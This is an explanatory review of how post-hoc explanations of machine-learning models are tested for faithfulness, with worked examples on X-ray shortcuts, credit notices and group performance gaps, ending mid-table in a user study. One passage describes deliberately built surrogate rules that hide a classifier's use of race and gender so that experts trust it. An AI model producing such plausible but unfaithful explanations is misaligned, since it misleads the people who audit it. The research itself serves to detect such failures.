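# Testing post-hoc explanations against model behaviour and performance gaps between groups

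## What does it mean for an explanation to be true to a model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. These explanations are needed because many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the parameters. The people who rely on them need them to be right about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, list some of these people: a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the cause of an error, and American lenders, who must by law give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision.

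A performance gap is the difference in how well a model does on different groups of people or cases. Measuring it takes only correct labels and a record of group membership. Researchers can use explanations and gaps to check each other, but they first need to know what each is evidence of.

### The main kinds of explanation

Most methods return a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, known as a saliency map. The simplest version uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the derivative of a class score (the number a network assigns to "dog", say) with respect to every pixel and plotted its absolute value. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

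Gradients can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input x, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, although there is no other input. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the slopes on the way:

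attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′). In the example, with a baseline of 0, x receives the full score of 1.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose units still correspond to rough positions in the picture. It averages the gradient of the class score over each of the layer's feature maps to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks in the paper.

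LIME and the general form of SHAP need no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of an input with random words or image patches missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages that shift over every possible order. These averages are the features' scores, and they sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

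Doctors seldom think in pixels, so concept scores explain a model's output using concepts that people recognise. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class. They collect striped images and random ones, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by the activity they cause in one of the network's layers. The classifier gives a direction for "striped" in that layer. The concept score is the share of zebra pictures for which the network's "zebra" output rises when the activity moves a little in that direction.

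A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained decision trees on the outputs of a black-box model and measured fidelity, meaning how closely the tree and the model agree on new cases. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. On a small prostate cancer dataset, their tree scored 0.900 for agreement with a model that scored only 0.749 against the true labels (both on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect).

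A language model can also explain its own answers, either by writing out its reasoning first, in what is called a chain of thought, or by giving reasons afterwards on request. Both kinds of explanation are text generated by the same model, and no formula relates them to the computation that produced the answer.

All attribution methods make assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the model x₁ × x₂, evaluated where both inputs equal 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). Both answers are correct, because each divides up the change in output from a different baseline, so it is hard to call a heat map true or false without knowing its baseline.

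### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. It can easily be one without being the other. For example, if a developer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a classifier, the generator learns to imitate human explanations, but nothing guarantees that its text reflects how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and assumes the model used that reason. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

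Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a similar case for bail decisions. They constructed a classifier that openly used race and gender, then searched for if-then rules that imitated its outputs but left out both features and included ones people expect to see, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when shown the rules than when shown the classifier itself. The rules could imitate the classifier without using race and gender because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. This is a problem for the earlier work on decision trees, which Bastani also co-wrote, where a good enough imitation was supposed to mirror the model's computation.

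Perfect fidelity means that the rules and the classifier agree on the people in the data. If only the race of one of those people is changed, the classifier may change its decision, but the rules cannot. Comparisons like this show whether an explanation is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition for language models on them, calling an explanation faithful if it makes the model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. In the test, an observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and guesses the model's answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve the guesses.

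Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. People judge its plausibility instead. Whether the model's answer is correct is no guide either, since a faithful explanation can show exactly how the model went wrong, a point that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats for language models. An explanation can also help users work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights would all be false, but users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions.

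An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that people can learn little from a heat map, even when there is a known right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers looked at saliency heat maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. The workers got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study does not settle whether the maps were unfaithful or the workers misread faithful ones, but the difference may matter little to someone who plans to check a model by looking at heat maps.

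Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simple enough for a person to understand leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a long series of such refutations unproductive, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every measure is a proxy with its own assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

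### Whether the feature matters in the world

A faithful and convincing explanation can still name a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes scientists who train a network to predict some phenomenon, explain the network, and then treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They justify this by checking reliability, which compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness, which compares the explanation with the model. Neither check examines how the phenomenon itself works, so Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show that the model works the same way as the phenomenon.

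In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted several features, including the laterality markers, which show left and right on the image. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the networks' outputs changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the maps were right that the networks used the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers revealed which source an image came from. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

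Testing at new hospitals would not help in the second case. Suppose patients' posture during the X-ray correlates with the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. A network that uses posture and a network that detects disease would then make the same predictions and pass the same validations. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the two networks, but by assumption no such patient appears. Someone would have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way, and both require already knowing something about the disease.

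The third case removes the misleading feature. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only the first shares its internal structure. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has the first model believes something true about the world, but only by luck, since equal reliability and an equally faithful explanation would have supported a false belief if she had the second. One could reply that the modeller should build causal knowledge into the model from the start. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but answer that the knowledge then came from the modeller.

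The argument seems sound, but a faithful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis to check against other evidence. Someone auditing a classifier also wants less from an explanation than these scientists do, because the network's dependence on a marker is already a finding. But the auditor needs some knowledge of radiology to call that dependence a fault, since a heat map shows a marker and a patch of cloudy lung in the same colours.

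### Performance gaps, and an example

When a classifier flags patients as sick, its true-positive rate is the share of sick patients it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Most classifiers compute a score for each patient and flag everyone above a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A performance gap is the difference between two groups in any of these measures. The choice of measure matters because two groups can have equal AUROCs but very different false-positive rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

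Suppose a pneumonia classifier flags every X-ray that has a certain scanner's marker in the corner. It also wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients whose X-rays lack the marker. The marker appears on the X-rays of 10% of healthy patients in group A and 40% in group B.

| Per 1,000 healthy patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker, all flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Without the marker, 10% flagged | 90 of 900 | 60 of 600 |
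| False-positive rate | 19% | 46% |

The gap is 27 percentage points. Suppose a doctor asks why the classifier flagged one of the patients with a marker, and gets a heat map that highlights the lungs. The heat map would look plausible, because pneumonia is in the lungs, but it would be false, because the classifier flags these patients whatever their lungs look like. A heat map that highlighted the marker would be faithful, but the doctor would probably think it was a mistake. The marker doesn't cause pneumonia, but it may still predict pneumonia in the training data if the images with the marker come from a scanner that serves the sickest wards. In that case the marker is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sound basis for the decision.

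It takes both analyses to arrive at the claim that the marker produces the gap. The two false-positive rates show where the classifier fails but not that a marker is involved, and a gap of the same size could have other causes. A faithful heat map shows that the classifier uses the marker, but not which group this harms more. If 25% of healthy patients in both groups carried the marker, the heat maps would look the same, but both false-positive rates would be 32.5% and there would be no gap. Erasing the marker from the images would test the claim. If the patients who had it are otherwise like the rest, both rates should fall to 10%.

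Selvaraju and colleagues used heat maps to examine a network that classified people in photographs as doctors or nurses. The network was only 82% accurate on test images, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The heat maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. This is consistent with what the heat maps suggested, although the new photographs may have helped in other ways.

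## How can an explanation be tested against the model's behaviour?

In most tests of an explanation, the tester changes the features that the explanation names, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. For example, erasing the scanner's marker from the X-rays would show whether the pneumonia classifier depends on it.

### Deleting and keeping the highlighted features

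DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two scores for explanations that highlight part of a text, as part of *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for text x, and let r be the highlighted words. When the text changes, m is still the probability of that original class.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

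sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model became less confident without the highlighted words. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low score is better. It means the model is nearly as confident with the highlighted words alone as with the whole text. Some methods score every word instead of highlighting a few. For these, the tester deletes (or keeps) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the results. The tester also needs the same figures for a random ranking, since some models lose confidence no matter which words the tester deletes. Researchers usually report the average over a dataset, which can hide a group of cases whose explanations are worse.

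On film reviews, LIME's ranking beat random rankings on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. The scores can also reveal that an explanation is plausible but not faithful. On articles about clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by the model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when the network combines them. This ranking matched the passages that people had marked far better than LIME's did, yet deleting its top words affected the model's confidence no more than deleting random ones. This may be partly because the model was poor at that task.

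Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, change the input x by a random amount I, use the attribution φ to predict how far the model's score s will fall, and compare the prediction with the actual fall:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and sums the results. An infidelity of 0 is a perfect score. In the earlier model x₁ × x₂, with both inputs at 1, setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1. The attribution (½, ½) predicts a fall of only ½, so its infidelity is ¼, while (1, 1) predicts the fall correctly and has an infidelity of 0. If the tester always sets both inputs to 0 together, the output still falls by 1, but now (½, ½) is exactly right and (1, 1) predicts a fall of 2. Yeh and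 colleagues show that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, so a developer who picks the changes largely determines which method scores best.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Most training data contains nothing like a text with half its words missing or a photograph with grey holes in it. If the output changes, the model may have lost information it was using or may only be reacting to a strange input, and a high comprehensiveness score isn't enough to tell which.

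In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) test attribution methods with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, blank out the top share, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with blanked-out pixels, these should not confuse it. If it is less accurate than a network trained on whole images, the missing pixels carried information about the label. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels because results vary between runs.

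*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the image was gone. Grad-CAM did much better, but smoothing another method's maps brought that method level with it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness. Blurry maps probably score better because following them removes whole patches, while following a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels that a network can use to guess what is missing. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore come from its coarse maps.

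*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. If a map removed exactly the pixels of a cat, the network could learn to recognise the cat-shaped hole. Redundant features are also a problem because, as Hooker and colleagues note, accuracy may not fall until all the features that carry the same information are gone.

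I think a more basic problem is that ROAR tests new networks.

*GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR's scores reflect how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model. A faithful heat map for the pneumonia classifier highlights the marker. ROAR erases the marker and trains a new network, which may learn to use the lungs instead and be just as accurate. The faithful map then gets a poor score because accuracy hasn't dropped. ROAR is useful for finding which pixels carry information about the disease, but much less useful for auditing a finished classifier.

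Soft masking keeps the original model but removes only some of the information in the masked parts of the input. The tester blurs pixels instead of blanking them, or weakens a word's numerical representation in proportion to its importance instead of removing the word. The altered input stays closer to the model's training data, but it may still be unlike that data, and a weakened word can still carry information.

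The other remedy is to train the model on inputs with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore the originals. When a tester later masks a word, the input resembles those the model was trained on. The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, this remedy doesn't help a hospital that has already bought a classifier trained the usual way.

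### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replace the network's weights with random numbers, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer only, and then redraw the map for the same image. This removes what the network learned from those weights, so a map that reflects the learning should change. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

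They compare the maps using the rank correlation of the pixels and measures of visual similarity. They also compare maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines this with Grad-CAM. A doctor using either method might see much the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything about disease.

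Passing the check proves little, because a method that used the weights to generate random noise would also pass, since new weights would produce new noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights. But the paper also suggests that random weights make a network's gradients noisier, so some of the change in the maps may be noise.

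Whether a method fails the randomisation test depends on the images. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary classification tasks, where a single object often dominates the picture and a map may highlight it whatever the network's weights are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test, so Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure doesn't show that its maps are useless on every task. The test is also stronger than randomisation because researchers know in advance which object the network must use. They get the same advantage when they plant a shortcut in the training data.

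### When the tests disagree

Suppose a classifier looks for negative film reviews. It gives every review a score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if the review contains word A (say, "terrible"), word B ("awful") or both, and adds 0.3 if it contains word C ("slow"). A review with all three words scores 1.0. Which word explains the score best?

| Explanation | Score with only these words | Score without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
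|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

A is a better explanation than C by sufficiency, because A alone is enough for a score of 0.7, but a worse one by comprehensiveness, because deleting A changes nothing while B is still there. The two measures also disagree about two-word explanations, with "A and C" better by sufficiency and "A and B" better by comprehensiveness. Infidelity doesn't resolve the disagreement either. If the tester deletes one word at a time, the best attribution by infidelity gives A and B 0 each and C 0.3, although deleting A and B together would lower the score by 0.6. SHAP, measured against a review with none of the three words, gives each word 0.3.

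The tests disagree in this example even though anyone can read the whole model. Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests can disagree using an equally open model, with four features and three explanations, each of which ranks first on one of the three tests. They argue that such disagreements come from ambiguity in what an explanation means, not from measurement error. Highlighting A could mean that the model needed A or that A was enough, and here only the second is true.

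Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness compares the original only with the text minus its highlighted words, and assesses the drop in the score. Infidelity compares many altered inputs, assesses each by the squared error of the prediction, and takes the average. The researchers rewrite eight published measures in this form. ROAR doesn't fit, since it changes the model as well as the inputs. They think no combination of choices is correct in general, and that people who use a test have to justify its choices by what the explanation is for.

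Their example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not prescribe a method for selecting them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

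Shanklin and colleagues first consider the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and Congress intended it partly to help people see where they fell short. Both are reasons to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

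Factors that act together are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on their own. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

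Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with A and B above. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, and they leave the choices of assessment and aggregation in the notices for later work. Their approach also carries the risk that a lender free to choose its test could choose one that its explanations pass. They recommend reporting the choices and the reasons for them, which would at least allow a regulator to dispute them.

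### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether attributions can answer users' questions, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

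Someone looks at the attribution and decides whether the model behaves in one way near the input (rising with income, say) or in another (falling). Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right in each case, taken over the worst model of each kind. The theorem is that, however the person reads the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

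An example with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value be 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily and reaches 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But at x = 1 a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The applicant wants to know the effect of such a small change, but the attribution depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant's value.

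The theorem needs two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or a single distant training example would. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models, which don't meet it.

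The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how the methods perform on real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image test was severe because it changed single pixels, while people usually look at regions. Still, the tabular results make it risky to treat a positive SHAP value as a reason to increase that feature, or a value near zero as proof that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues (2021) drew the latter conclusion about eligibility criteria for cancer trials.

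The theorem does not rule out other tests. The gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, one can run the model many times on altered inputs, provided there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the output can never change faster than the input. Roughly 20,000 runs are then enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, detecting over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few pixels but not for searching a whole image.

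### Predicting the effects of interventions

Several papers from 2026 judge an attribution by whether it predicts what an intervention will do. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the predicted change in the output to be within a fixed tolerance of the actual change, for a stated family of interventions. It resembles infidelity, but infidelity is an average, so it can be low even when one error is large. Validity requires that the model's training covered interventions of that kind, which excludes the strange inputs that make deletion tests hard to interpret.

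An attribution can meet both conditions and still mislead through its label. Madsen and colleagues imagine an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution could predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, but a reader who saw only the label would not learn that gender was involved.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked such predictions inside GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the activity in one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution. Then they increased each of 116 features inside the language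 model and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

The correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.256. The correlation for direction (whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. When the classifier was a small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but still predicted the effects poorly. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Such agreement is also not common. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

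SHAP may not be the only cause of these low figures. It explained the classifier, whereas the interventions tested the language model, and the two may use the same features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, to find out whether the scores identify what matters to the language model. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, and the correlations did not hold across repeated smaller samples of features. It is good evidence that importance and direction need separate tests, but it can't show how well SHAP works elsewhere.

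FAX, a system presented in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), tests an explanation against the model's behaviour before anyone sees it. A language model drafts an explanation of the model's decision, using SHAP and other tools, and splits the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, the language model plans up to three tests, such as editing the input and running the model being explained on the result. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that the tests contradict, and drops or qualifies the rest.

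The researchers tried FAX on three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game, each with different goals. To score an explanation, they had another language model use it to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, then ran the program to check. Predictions based on FAX's explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When they rewrote the draft explanation without testing its claims, the figure was 18%, so the improvement came from the tests. However, the predictions come from the explanation itself, so simple claims may lead to easier questions.

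The same study shows that a plausible explanation can pass a prediction test without being based on the classifier. On familiar tabular datasets, a language model with no access to the classifier wrote explanations that scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. The explanations probably drew on general knowledge of how such classifiers behave. When the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from a dataset about reoffending and retrained the classifier, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

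Running the model reliably shows the effect of the edit tested, but choosing which edit to test still takes judgement. In the film review example, a tester who deletes A sees no change and may reject the claim that A contributed to the score, even though deleting B first and then A would lower the score by 0.6.

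## Do explanations expose a shortcut planted in the model?

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model so that they know in advance what it relies on. They add an irrelevant signal to the training examples of one class, train a network on the data, and check whether an explanation points to the signal. An early test of this kind used pictures of zebras and cabs with captions written into them.

Researchers must first confirm that the model has learned to use the planted shortcut. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), adding coughs to speech recordings labelled "happy" raised the AUROC for that class from 0.761 to 0.943, which strongly suggests that the model used the coughs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a more direct check. The researchers put a patch on some of the dog pictures in a training set and the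 same patch on test pictures of ships. The more dog pictures had the patch in training, the worse the model did on the patched ships.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations would help an engineer discover a shortcut she doesn't know about. In their example, she has to check a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays and relies on a hospital tag in the images.

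The researchers planted three signals: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not. The networks classified hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. In each case, only one class had the signal in its training images, which for the hand X-rays was the pre-puberty class.

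To measure how much a network relies on a signal, the researchers take images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the pre-puberty class. They add the signal and run the network again.

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the pre-puberty class

A network that scores above 0.85 counts as spurious. A normal network must score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The test therefore compares networks that depend almost completely on a signal with networks that nearly ignore it.

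For feature attributions, the researchers compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used the index in three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
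- **Cause for concern** compares the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because the defective network's maps then look like the sound network's.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because it can look as if the sound network uses the signal.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. These are the results for bone age:

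| Measure | Tag, first three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, first three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but none reliably highlighted the blurred background. Guided Backpropagation detected the tag best but also gave the most false alarms. This fits its failure on the randomisation test, since a method that outlines a tag whatever the network has learned will score well on detection without showing whether the network uses the tag.

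The other methods also produce false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared a sound network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a network that uses the tag. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. An engineer who suspected that the network used the tag could easily mistake such a map for confirmation.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown signal, but values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity under their own guide, so the two networks' maps did differ. I doubt this difference would help the engineer.

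She has no sound network to compare with, and two sound networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. This measure also assumes that she looks only at images without the tag. If she opened a tagged one, the map might well highlight the tag, as saliency maps highlighted the laterality markers in the chest X-rays. She would still need to swap or erase the tag to rule out a false alarm.

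### Concept scores and training images

Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored the planted signals and six regions of the hand that radiologists examine, including the wrist and finger joints. The scores distinguished spurious networks from normal ones when the concepts included the tag or the stripes, but failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When they scored only the anatomical regions, they could not tell the two kinds of network apart, so an engineer who never thought to test for a tag would see nothing wrong.

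A method called ACE cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so that users don't have to think of the concept themselves. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a given test image. For a test image with a planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained the signal if the network relied on it. This difference appeared for all three signals, including the blur, but to detect the shortcut, the engineer has to choose a test image that contains the signal and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. One standard quality measure, the number of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, was misleading because it improved when the network relied on the planted signal.

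### The blinded study

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
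|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
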